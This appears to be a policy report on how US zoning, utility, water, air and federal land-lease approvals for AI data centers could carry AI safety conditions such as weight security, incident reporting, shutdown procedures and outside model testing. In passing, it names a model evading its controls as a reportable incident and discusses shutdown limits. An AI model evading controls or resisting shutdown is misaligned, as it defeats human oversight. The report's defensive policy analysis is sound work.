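# AI safety conditions in spectrum, water, zoning and power approvals

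## The approvals an AI data center needs and who grants them

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centers. To build one in the United States, a company needs permission from several public bodies. A city or county decides what the owner may put on the land, a utility and its state regulator decide on the power connection, and other agencies control water use and air pollution. None of these bodies has a mandate to oversee AI. They are incidental regulators, which affect AI only because they control land, power, water, air emissions or radio spectrum that AI facilities need. An AI safety condition would be a term that one of these bodies attaches to its approval, meant to reduce the harm that the AI systems themselves could do.

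People look to these bodies partly because they can already veto projects, and opponents of data centers have shown that this power works. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a report on data centers in Georgia, cites a count by the tracking project Data Center Watch. Opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion in projects in the second quarter of 2025, by that count, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. The total includes delays, so it overstates final refusals.

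The other reason is that, as of early December 2026, the United States had no general licence for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. The president could hardly have imposed such a requirement alone, because a compulsory permit would need a basis in an existing statute or a new one from Congress, as the legal forum Just Security pointed out in June.

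The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the framework had become "de facto licensing" once the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and forced them out of public access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, used the same label in October, when the government had still not published the framework and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Even on this reading, the federal government intervenes around the release of a model, while a zoning board acts before the first training run.

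Legislators have not created a licence either. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which is still a bill in Congress, would add independent audits and risk assessments, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senators had reached no agreement in late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). On December 4, the Associated Press still described federal action as an ambition in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

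### What a frontier AI data center is

The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, describes an AI data center as "just a group of buildings stuffed with computers". AI data centers differ from older ones mostly in scale. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) notes that operators long built facilities of one or two megawatts (MW). New requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 MW and can approach 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt. A frontier AI data center, which can train a model at or near the state of the art, is near the top of that range.

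Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026. xAI's Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These are estimates, and about one in five of Epoch's estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. They cover only IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs. Facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. Anyone who writes a size threshold into a permit therefore has to specify whether it refers to IT power or facility power.

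Nearly all that electricity turns into heat. Chillers and fans stand outside the buildings or on their roofs, next to rows of backup generators, and Epoch AI uses this equipment to identify data centers in satellite images. Neighbors of working sites report a constant hum. To draw a city's worth of power, remove the heat and install dozens of backup generators, a company needs land, a utility connection, permits for the exhaust and usually water, whereas it can write software without anyone's approval. It also cannot easily abandon the project once it has started. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that capital costs are about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power and that reaching the first gigawatt takes 1 to 3.6 years of construction.

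### Which approvals leave room for terms

How much a public body can ask of a developer depends on the legal form of its approval. A by-right approval is one the agency must grant once the applicant meets listed requirements. If the plans satisfy the fire code, for example, a building official must issue the permit and cannot withhold it until the company agrees to let outsiders test its models.

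When an approval is discretionary, the agency weighs the case and may refuse or attach conditions. Examples include rezoning and the conditional use permit, also called a special use permit, which allows a use of land only under conditions set for that site.

Public bodies also make contracts when they lease land, sell water and sign development agreements, and they can bargain over the terms like any landlord or supplier, within legal limits. In January 2025, the federal government proposed including AI security terms in leases for data centers on federal land. A contract also binds a company, unlike a promise. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of 2026, a White House initiative, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others promised to bring or buy new power generation for their data centers. Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* advises developers and communities to treat the pledge only as a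 guide, because it is voluntary and depends on politics.

Discretionary approvals and contracts can therefore include negotiated terms. Almost all the terms now in use are infrastructure conditions, which deal with the facility's physical or financial effects. For example, Phoenix, Arizona, requires a landscaped strip 30 feet wide around a data center, according to the AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*. A safety condition deals with harm from the AI systems. It might require the operator to protect its models' weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. A term's purpose determines which kind it is. An order to cut power use during a heat wave may stop a training run, but it is an infrastructure condition because its purpose is to protect the grid.

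### Land and zoning

The developer usually starts with the city or county, where staff check whether the zoning code permits a data center on the site. If it does, the project may need only an administrative review against existing standards. If it does not, the developer has to ask for a rezoning, which elected officials decide on, normally after a public hearing. The contractors' association AGC says in *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations* that more local governments now require conditional or special use permits for data centers. This requirement moves a project from by-right to discretionary review.

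The developer then needs site plan approval, which involves checks on traffic, drainage and noise, followed by building and fire permits. Fire officials look at fuel storage, batteries and emergency access.

Land-use approval sometimes comes from a state body rather than the city. In Utah, the Military Installation Development Authority takes over land-use decisions inside its project areas. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) opens with the warning that "no single agency approves a data center", and many of the reviews it lists run at the same time.

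### Electricity

A data center is a large load, an electricity customer big enough to need its own connection study. The study determines whether the grid can serve the site reliably and what new equipment that would require. *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, December 2025) found no standard federal process for these studies. Sites that need several hundred megawatts usually connect to the high-voltage transmission system, and the transmission provider runs the study unless the local utility owns the connecting equipment and does the work itself. The developer and the utility then sign a service agreement, which typically sets a minimum bill, a schedule for adding load and the developer's share of upgrade costs. According to AGC, the whole process takes 24 to 60 months or more.

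A state public utility commission oversees the utility. It approves the tariff, which sets the prices and terms on which the utility must serve a class of customers, and in some states it also reviews individual contracts with large customers. Legally, it is mostly concerned with whether other customers would end up paying for the new one and whether service would stay reliable. Utah has special rules for projects that expect to reach 100 MW within five years. The commission there handles large-load contracts in a public docket, but the statute does not require a notice or comment period for each project, so an outsider who wants to propose a term may not be invited to.

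Developers can also generate their own power. Announced plans include 360 MW of on-site gas turbines at Stargate in Abilene and 4.5 GW at a project in Homer City, Pennsylvania. States decide where most power plants can be built, including those on a data center's own land. However, nuclear plants need a federal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a new interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Some developers told reporters and regulators that generating their own power is faster because it avoids steps required for a utility's plants. In Utah, the state commission has little or no role in some private generation arrangements.

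### Water and air

The law firm Nixon Peabody warned developers in *Water, air, and backup power* (2026) that permitting risk was increasingly concentrated in water conservation, air permits for backup power and the choice of cooling system.

The city's own utility often decides whether a data center gets water. Rogers and colleagues found that data centers in Georgia typically buy water from municipal systems, which also treat the wastewater, and they cite an expectation that one facility could need up to a quarter of a community's supply. The utility has to decide whether it has enough capacity and who pays for more. A state water agency is directly involved when the developer wants its own wells or water rights. In Utah, the public then has 20 days to protest.

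The developer also needs permission to discharge water from the site. Wastewater sent to the city sewer is subject to the utility's rules. Discharging it into a river requires a Clean Water Act permit, usually issued by the state, that limits pollutants and waste heat. For rainwater running off the construction site, the builder only has to file a notice and accept standard terms.

A data center needs air permits if it burns fuel on site. Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, a state or local agency must approve a new source of pollution before construction and decide whether its emissions would stay within legal limits. Most data centers have faced only light review. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025 and listed 184 air permits for them, the vast majority for diesel backup engines, which agencies tend to class as minor sources because they seldom run.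 Turbines that supply the main power can make a campus a major source, which brings stricter review and a separate operating permit, known as Title V, that the operator must renew at least every five years. An applicant that meets the air rules can generally expect its permit, but for major sources the agency uses judgment about which pollution controls to require.

### Environmental review and communications licences

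Federal environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act applies to decisions by federal agencies, so a data center on private land may never trigger it. The unsigned Compute Law Blog lists the usual triggers as a federal permit, federal land, or enough federal money to make the project a major federal action. Filling a protected wetland, for example, would trigger review because it requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Some states have their own review laws that cover state and local decisions. Under both federal and state review laws, the agency must complete a study before it decides, but the power to refuse the project has to come from another law.

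Most developers have little to do with communications licences because data centers send their traffic over fiber-optic cable, which uses no licensed spectrum. If an operator wants microwave links or a satellite ground station, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers whether a licence would serve the public interest.

### A 500-megawatt example

A hypothetical developer wants to build a training campus with 500 MW of facility power on farmland it owns at the edge of a mid-sized city. The land needs rezoning. The campus will connect to the grid, but that takes years, so on-site gas turbines will power it first and then serve as backup. The city will supply water and take the wastewater. The site has no protected wetlands, the project uses no federal land or money, and fiber will carry its data traffic.

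At Epoch's ratios, the campus would have about 360 to 420 MW of IT power, somewhat more than a third of New Carlisle's, and would cost around $15 billion. It could probably train a model near the state of the art in 2026, but it would soon fall behind because the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

| Approval | Who grants it | What they decide | Legal form |
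|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council | Whether to allow industrial use of farmland | Discretionary |
| Conditional use permit, if the new zone requires one | Planning commission or city council | Whether the campus suits the site, and on what terms | Discretionary |
| Site plan, building and fire permits | City staff, building and fire officials | Whether the plans meet the codes | Mostly by-right |
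| Grid connection and service agreement | Utility or transmission provider | What upgrades the load needs and who pays | Contract, within the tariff |
| Review of the service agreement, in some states | State utility commission | Whether the terms are fair to other customers | Discretionary |
| Siting of the turbines, in some states | State siting board or commission | Whether the plant may go there | Discretionary |
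| Water and sewer service | City utility | Whether the system has capacity | Contract |
| Construction stormwater coverage | State environmental agency | Whether the builder accepts standard terms | By-right |
| Air permits for turbines and backup engines | State or local air agency | Whether emissions meet the limits | Mostly by-right, with judgment on controls |
| Environmental review, in some states | The agency making the decision | What the effects would be | Study, not a permission |
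| Spectrum licence | FCC | Whether a licence serves the public interest | Discretionary, but not needed here |

The developer can avoid or reduce its need for several of these approvals by changing the design. Cooling that recirculates water reduces how much the data center needs from the city, and a campus that permanently runs on its own turbines may not need the utility. The developer would have a harder time avoiding the city council, unless it found land where the zoning already allowed a data center.

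## What a safety condition could require, and the federal lease terms of 2025

The city council that has to rezone the farmland in the 500-megawatt example could ask for anything from the names of the companies using the buildings to a say over what they train there. The conditions below are ordered by how much they interfere with the developer's business, starting with the least. Most of the more intrusive ones are also harder for a planning department to check.

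### Possible conditions and how to check them

The mildest condition is a duty to name the operator and tenants. One company may own a data center while another runs it and a third trains models there. The applicant is often a company formed for the project. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026) lists the tenant on federal land at Portsmouth, Ohio, as Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, and an official can learn little from that name about whose models will run there. The condition should cover the owner, the operator and any tenant with more than a set share of the computing capacity, and it should require an update when one of them changes. A statement signed by a company officer and the relevant pages of the leases would show compliance. Without this information, an agency may impose its other conditions on a firm that owns the building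 but has no control over the models.

A duty to report computing capacity is slightly more demanding. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A permit could use the same measure, or the number of chips or megawatts of IT power. The main evidence is the operator's inventory and purchase records, which can be checked against the electricity meter. If an operator declares 100,000 chips that draw 1.5 kilowatts each, including their share of server power, the hardware needs about 150 MW, and the operator would have to explain a reading of 300 MW. The meter cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for users.

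Physical and cyber security conditions cover fences, guards, staff vetting, access to the server halls and network defenses. Auditors already certify companies against general standards such as ISO 27001, so the operator can submit a certificate if the audit covered the site. Requesting the full audit report is risky because public-records laws may require a city to release it, and a list of the site's weaknesses would help an attacker. The auditor can instead send a letter with the result and keep the report available for inspection on site.

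Protecting model weights is a narrower and more demanding form of security. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A condition can require one of these levels. An independent assessor would then report how many people can read the weights, whether the network limits how much data can leave, and whether a hired team of attackers managed to steal a copy. Developers usually keep the same weights at several sites, so a condition that covers one building may leave an easier target elsewhere.

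Incident reporting requires the operator to tell a named body when something goes wrong. The drafter has to set a deadline and define an incident, such as theft of weights or a model that evades its controls. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A city could ask for a copy of that report, which would be almost no extra work for the company. Compliance is hard to prove, because an operator that reports no incidents may have had none or may have hidden them. An annual signed statement helps, especially if an auditor can compare it with the operator's internal incident log.

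An agreed shutdown procedure sets out who can order a halt, on what grounds, and how staff would stop the work. Training runs save their progress at intervals, so an operator can usually stop one and resume it later. Stopping a model that hospitals or banks depend on is riskier, and a city official is poorly placed to judge when to do it. Tying the trigger to the developer's own safety policy or to a federal body's decision would be safer. Evidence of compliance would be a written plan, a contact who answers at any hour, and a timed drill, which the utility can confirm from the drop in the site's power use. Shutting down one site does not stop copies of the model running at another.

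Outside testing gives evaluators access to the models themselves. A planning department cannot do this work, so the condition has to name an evaluator or specify how to choose one. The evaluator can then certify which version it tested, when, with what access, and whether it had enough time, so the agency can confirm that the testing took place without seeing the results. Testing does not restrain anyone unless the condition also states what follows from a bad result, and a condition that does so starts to resemble a license for the model.

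Limits on what an operator may train are the most intrusive conditions. A permit might cap the computation in a single training run or forbid training on certain biological data. The 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 500-megawatt campus could perform that many in about twelve days if it had 280,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and used 35 percent of that peak. A cap at that level would rule out most of the work a developer would build such a campus to do. An inspector checking the cap would need job logs, records from the chips, and some assurance that the developer had not split the run across several sites.

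### Executive Order 14141

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), is the nearest thing to a model text for such conditions. President Biden signed it on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each identify, if possible, at least three sites that they could lease to private companies for frontier AI data centers. The departments were to choose the companies by June 30, 2025, and the leases would set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026 and reaching full capacity by the end of 2027. Tenants would own the facilities and pay the costs, including fair market value for the land.

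Section 4(e) required applicants to submit a plan for the frontier AI training they proposed to do at the site. They also had to propose "lab-security measures", which the order defined as steps against physical, cyber or other threats to the data center and the information in it, including rules on access for people and materials. Section 4(g) made safety and security measures a criterion for choosing the winners, along with financing, energy efficiency, labor standards and the soundness of the company's governance. The government could use the training plan in making that choice, but none of the lease terms in section 4(h) required the winner to follow it.

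Section 4(h)(iv) covered security once the tenant was on the land. The lease would require the tenant to meet technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and to protect property that included model weights. The order left the choice of standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI Safety Institute within it, in consultation with defense, energy and intelligence officials. This approach is useful for any incidental regulator, since the lease can name the body that picks the standard and leave the technical content to people who understand it. The duty covered weights kept at the site and any that the tenant produced or handled through its work there, so a tenant could not escape it just by moving a copy to another building.

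Section 4(h)(v) covered model testing. Companies that owned or operated the data centers would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to facilitate "collaborative research and evaluations" on models developed, run or stored there, in order to assess national-security and other significant risks. A memorandum of understanding is often not enforceable as a contract, and the order did not require a model to pass any test or the company to delay a release. If a cloud company signed and only rented its machines to an AI developer, the obligation would fall on the cloud company even though the developer held the models, unless the memorandum or the rental contract required the developer to cooperate.

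Section 4(h)(vii) also required companies to assess regularly, with the government, the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. Where procurement law allowed, they also had to commit to giving the government access to those models for national-security uses. The clause combined a safety condition with a purchasing arrangement. Section 4(h)(vi) required tenants to report who was financing the facility and the models running in it, and to limit the involvement of anyone whom either department considered a security risk.

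Section 4(i) covered hardware through regulations as well as leases. Within a year, the Secretary of Defense was to issue rules requiring heightened safeguards for computing equipment on military sites, based on the high-impact standards the government applies to cloud services. The rules would include penalties and be reviewed by the secretary every year. The Energy Department would impose substantively the same requirements on its own land "to the extent authorized by law". The order went as far as outside testing on the scale of conditions above, but it skipped some milder ones. Section 4 contained no general duty to report AI incidents and no shutdown procedure. It also set no limit on training.

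Section 4 repeatedly uses qualifiers such as "consistent with applicable law". They matter because a president cannot create leasing powers by executive order, so each term had to fit the statute under which the department leased the land. For military land, that statute is 10 U.S.C. 2667, which lets the secretary set terms that he or she considers will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. The order repeated that wording almost exactly. This gave the drafters a strong legal basis, but it also allowed a later secretary to leave model testing out of the lease if he or she saw no benefit in it to defense or the public interest.

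### Revocation and the leases since

No secretary had to use that exit, because President Trump revoked the earlier order on July 23, 2025. Section 4 of his Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), did so in a single sentence and gave no reason. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained of "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in the Biden order. The revocation also removed that order's security and testing terms, almost six months before the hardware regulations were due.

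Apparently nobody signed a lease on the old terms. The Energy Department issued its request for Idaho National Laboratory on September 8, 2025, more than six weeks after the old order was revoked. The department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) calls it the first such solicitation under President Trump. According to a list by the law firm Perkins Coie, requests for Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed on September 30 and one for Paducah on October 31. The Air Force issued its invitation in October 2025 and the Army in January 2026, and both tied them to the new order.

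That order reopened federal land with far fewer terms. Section 9 directed the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites for data centers and the Secretary of Defense to lease land competitively, "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection is the military's term for keeping its people and bases safe from attack, and does not cover what an AI model can do or who might steal it.

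The Energy Department's largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant, where the SoftBank subsidiary SB Energy plans a 10 GW data center (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, March 2026). By the end of April, a tenant had leased about 189 acres there. The department's public notice gives the acreage and the permitted use, AI and cloud data centers, but no security terms. At Paducah, Kentucky, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) covers jobs, power plants and protection for electricity customers. The power agreement still needed approval from the Kentucky Public Service Commission, so even a project on federal land can depend on a state regulator.

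In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the country's nuclear weapons complex, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center at Savannah River. Any agreement is subject to "safety and security evaluations" (NNSA, 2026), but the announcement does not extend these to AI models, and at a nuclear site the phrase usually refers to nuclear safety and security. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy is not accepting the proposals it requested, Pounds reported in August in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

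The military's terms mostly protect the base. In October 2025, the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres on five bases. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defense researcher, told reporters that letting many outsiders onto a base left "a lot of room for potential espionage", and the Air Force replied that it would take proper precautions, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025). One precaution, described in Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, is to try to set a new perimeter so that the data center has its own entrance. If that is not feasible, the tenant's workers must meet the base's security requirements. A new perimeter protects the base from the data center, but it may leave the data center less protected than it would be inside the base.

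The Army came closer to the Biden terms. In its January 2026 request for four installations (Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground), it asked applicants for a security plan against cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, according to the defense technology outlet DefenseScoop. Army leases of this kind also give the agency a right to inspect, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026). Together, the plan and the inspection right could support a real safety condition if the lease made the plan binding and the plan covered model weights.

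The Army does not appear to have waited for security assessments before choosing developers. In March, it selected the investment firm Carlyle for exclusive negotiations at Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*). Two months later, the member of Congress for the Fort Bliss area wrote that, according to Army representatives, the anti-terrorism and force protection assessments were still incomplete (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). The Army has since offered land at nine bases on 25-year leases, with proposals due on January 18, 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Advocates of a safety term in those leases can argue for it until negotiations end.

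The government can get much stricter terms when it is also a customer. Doran and colleagues note that federal purchasing contracts typically include cybersecurity requirements, incident reporting and audit rights. Those terms come with a purchase, but the Air Force has not committed to buy anything from its sites, which it expects to serve mainly commercial users.

### Why a landlord has more freedom than a regulator

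Under Executive Order 14141, the federal government could ask for model testing in a lease, as a landowner, although no statute required AI companies in general to do it. A regulator needs legal authority for each burden it places on a company, whereas a landowner can refuse to deal at all, as Oregon has done with its ban on projects involving state land. A company that dislikes the terms can build somewhere else.

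Courts recognize this difference for states and cities under the market-participant doctrine. When a government buys, sells or leases as a private party would, it is free of some of the rules that restrain it as a regulator, including preemption, in which a higher level of government's law overrides a state or local rule. In the Boston Harbor case of 1993, a Massachusetts agency required every contractor on a harbor cleanup to accept a labor agreement. The Supreme Court held that federal labor law did not preempt the requirement, because the agency was managing its own project. *Sprint Spectrum v. Mills* (2002) is a closer parallel to a data center lease. A New York school district leased a roof for a phone antenna and set a lower limit on radio emissions than federal rules did. A federal appeals court upheld the term because it applied to one lease of one building.

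A government loses this freedom when it uses its contracts to set policy for conduct outside them. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court treated this as punishment, and therefore as regulation, which federal law preempted. Lower courts often ask whether a term serves the government's own interest in the deal and whether it is narrow enough to rule out a wider policy aim. The penalty for breaking a term can also matter. The Port of Los Angeles put parking and signage rules into its agreements with trucking companies and backed them with criminal penalties, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the port was acting as a regulator.

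If the city in the 500-megawatt example owned the farmland, it could set safety conditions in the lease. A term requiring good security at the campus would protect the city's property and its neighbors, and would probably count as a landlord's term. A requirement that the tenant submit all its models for testing, wherever it trained them, would look much more like the Wisconsin rule. A cap on training at the site is harder to classify. Private landlords often restrict how their premises are used, but the city would be acting on a risk to the world at large, so a court might treat the cap as AI policy rather than a landlord's term.

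The doctrine has a separate limit for trade between states. Alaska sold its timber on condition that buyers process it in Alaska before shipping it out. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices concluded that a state acting as a seller cannot use the sale to control what happens in a later market. By that reasoning, a landlord's terms about how a tenant sells a finished model would be harder to defend than terms about the building. The doctrine does not protect a lease term that violates a constitutional right such as free speech.

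The federal government is in a different position, because its leases are an exercise of federal power. Even so, one federal statute can bar what an agency wants to do under another. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court struck down an order by President Clinton that penalized contractors for permanently replacing strikers. The government argued that it was only acting as a buyer, but the court found that it was regulating in conflict with labor law. Executive Order 14141 was narrower, because it applied only to companies that chose to lease particular sites. The term most vulnerable to a legal challenge was probably the one on testing, which extended to models that a company had trained elsewhere and only ran on federal land.

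### Trading faster permits for stronger security

Even where the government is legally free to require model testing in a lease, a developer with suitable private land has no reason to accept that condition in exchange for a site. The government has to offer something scarcer than land, which for a company racing to build is time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed such an exchange in its *Compute in America* series, which began in 2024. The federal government would speed up permits and power for very large AI data centers, and developers that accepted this help would commit to stronger security. A later version of the idea, "special compute zones", would concentrate clusters of at least five gigawatts in chosen regions.

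One practical reason to make the trade at the permit stage is that guarded server halls, separate networks and screened equipment are much cheaper to design into a campus than to add once it is running. A company may also hesitate to pay for them if its rivals do not. But faster review can mean less scrutiny of noise, water and air pollution, in which case the neighbors would bear the harm while most of the benefit went to the rest of the world. Strict security also takes time to build, which could use up some of the time the developer gained.

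Executive Order 14141 in effect made this bargain, offering land and quick federal permits in exchange for security and testing. The July 2025 order kept the government's offer but dropped the conditions. A data center project now qualifies for the order's quicker environmental reviews if it adds more than 100 MW of load or its sponsor commits at least $500 million, regardless of how it protects model weights. To revive the exchange, a federal agency would have to offer something developers don't already get without safety conditions. Cities and utilities can still offer faster handling in their own queues, and because a large grid connection can take years, a developer might agree to a lot in return for a faster one.

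## Whether the agency has the power to impose the condition

A developer that needs a permit quickly may accept a safety condition without challenging its legality. But an applicant's consent generally cannot give an agency authority it lacks. If the developer changes its mind, or the next applicant refuses the same condition, a court may have to decide whether the agency had the power to impose it.

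When an agency acts as a regulator rather than a landlord, a court is unlikely to uphold a condition that fails any of four tests. The condition must serve the purpose of the statute behind the approval. The legislature must have given that agency the power to impose it. The condition must have a link, or nexus, to the project's effects and be in proportion to them. The agency must also have had evidence for the condition and given reasons for it.

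### The purpose of the statute

Many statutes tell a regulator to approve what is in the public interest. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. FPC* (1976) that such a standard does not cover everything that is good for the public, so an agency cannot use it to justify an AI safety condition merely because safer AI would benefit the public.

In 1972, the civil rights organization NAACP and several other groups asked the Federal Power Commission, the predecessor of FERC, for a rule against job discrimination by the electricity and gas companies it regulated. The rule would have required the companies to adopt affirmative action programs and allowed people who believed a company had discriminated against them to complain to the commission. According to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that heard the case first, the proposal would also have declared equal employment opportunity an element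 of the "public interest". The commission replied that it had no power to adopt the rule.

The Supreme Court agreed that the commission had no general power to prohibit discrimination. It held that a public-interest standard does not give a regulator "a broad license to promote the general public welfare". The standard takes its meaning from the purpose of the statute, and the main purpose of these two energy statutes was to encourage plentiful supplies at reasonable prices. The justices accepted that ending discrimination was an important national goal and that Congress could have given the commission that job, but found that it had not.

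The commission did have power over discrimination where it affected rates. If a court orders a company to give back pay to workers it unlawfully refused to hire, the company pays twice for the same work, and the commission should stop it from charging customers for the second payment. The appeals court had listed six possible costs of discrimination, but the Supreme Court limited the commission to costs that a court or another agency had quantified. Justice Powell added that three of the six, including boycotts and low morale among minority workers, were too speculative to use in setting rates.

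A state utility commission with a similar statute could not require model testing just because dangerous AI would be bad for the public. It could address the part of the risk that affects electricity customers. For example, it could require a larger deposit in case hackers steal a model's weights and the developer closes the campus for a year, leaving other customers to pay for a new substation. It could also require safeguards on the campus control network if an intruder could suddenly disconnect 500 MW of load. Both would be infrastructure conditions, even if they led the developer to improve its security in general. State courts do not have to follow the 1976 decision when they interpret state statutes, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

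The same kind of condition can be lawful for one agency and unlawful for another. When the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reviewed five federal regulators in the 1970s, only the FCC had rules against job discrimination by its licensees. The Supreme Court suggested in a footnote that the FCC's rules were justified because the FCC had to ensure that broadcasters' programs fairly reflected the tastes and views of minority groups, and hiring could affect that. Nobody had made a similar argument that a power company needed a diverse workforce to produce energy at reasonable rates. An agency that wants to impose a safety condition has to find a similar link between the condition and its own statute.

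Some statutes leave almost no room for an AI safety condition. The Florida water law at issue in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) allows reasonable permit conditions that are necessary to prevent harm to the district's water resources, which rules out a condition requiring model testing. Zoning laws have a wider purpose, since most state versions descend from a 1920s model act that let cities regulate land use to promote "health, safety, morals, or the general welfare of the community". A fire at a data center campus would harm that community. A model that helped someone build a weapon might harm people anywhere, but living near the campus would not put the city's residents in greater danger.

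### Whether the legislature gave the power to this body

States have a general power, called the police power, to protect health, safety and welfare. Cities, counties and state agencies have only the share of it that the state gives them. Under Dillon's rule, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grant fairly implies, and those essential to the local government's purposes. Courts resolve reasonable doubts about whether a power exists against the local government. Under home rule, a state constitution or statute gives a local government general authority over local affairs, so it does not need a separate grant for each measure, although it usually cannot contradict state law. A state may use home rule for its cities and something closer to Dillon's rule for its counties, so the drafter has to check which rule applies to the particular body.

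In Texas, cities can zone, but counties typically have no power to block development. Almost half of the data centers planned in the state would be in unincorporated areas, compared with 12 percent of existing ones, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June. Hood County's commissioners rejected one developer's concept plan because it lacked information such as its water source, then postponed a vote on another. Developers sued the county twice (The Texas Tribune, 2026). *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) describes a vote on approving the Comanche Circle project without conditions after the developer threatened to sue. A county with doubtful authority may therefore give up its conditions before any judge considers them.

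The dispute in Hood County was mostly about where its powers came from. State Senator Paul Bettencourt warned that county commissioners have only the powers that the constitution or a statute expressly gives them, The Texas Tribune reported. State Representative Shelby Slawson accepted that principle but argued that a 1999 law expressly gives Hood County regulatory authority to protect the watershed around Lake Granbury, according to Texas Scorecard. If she is right, the county could probably attach conditions about runoff or water use, but it would struggle to justify a model-testing condition under a law meant to protect a watershed.

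The state attorney general considered a similar question in *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), after Franklin County proposed a moratorium on solar farms. The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don't have the power to ban solar farms* (2023) reports that Texas law gave counties no specific authority to ban them, and that the counties' powers over roads and public health probably did not extend to a ban. A lawyer for local residents replied that such an opinion does not bind anyone. The opinion still indicates how a court might treat a county that used its road powers to regulate AI.

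Federal agencies get their powers from Congress. For forty years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, even if the agency's is reasonable. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially on facts within its expertise. A court would take the Army Corps of Engineers' view seriously on what damages a wetland, but probably not on how to evaluate an AI model.

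Agencies keep discretion where Congress gave it to them. The Supreme Court noted that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can leave an agency room to choose. A reviewing court then checks that the agency stayed within its boundaries and reasoned properly. The statute on leasing military land gives the secretary this kind of discretion. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, the Congressional Research Service expects the *Loper Bright* decision to matter much more in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court. A dispute over a single permit would probably end in a lower court. State courts have their own rules on deference to state agencies.

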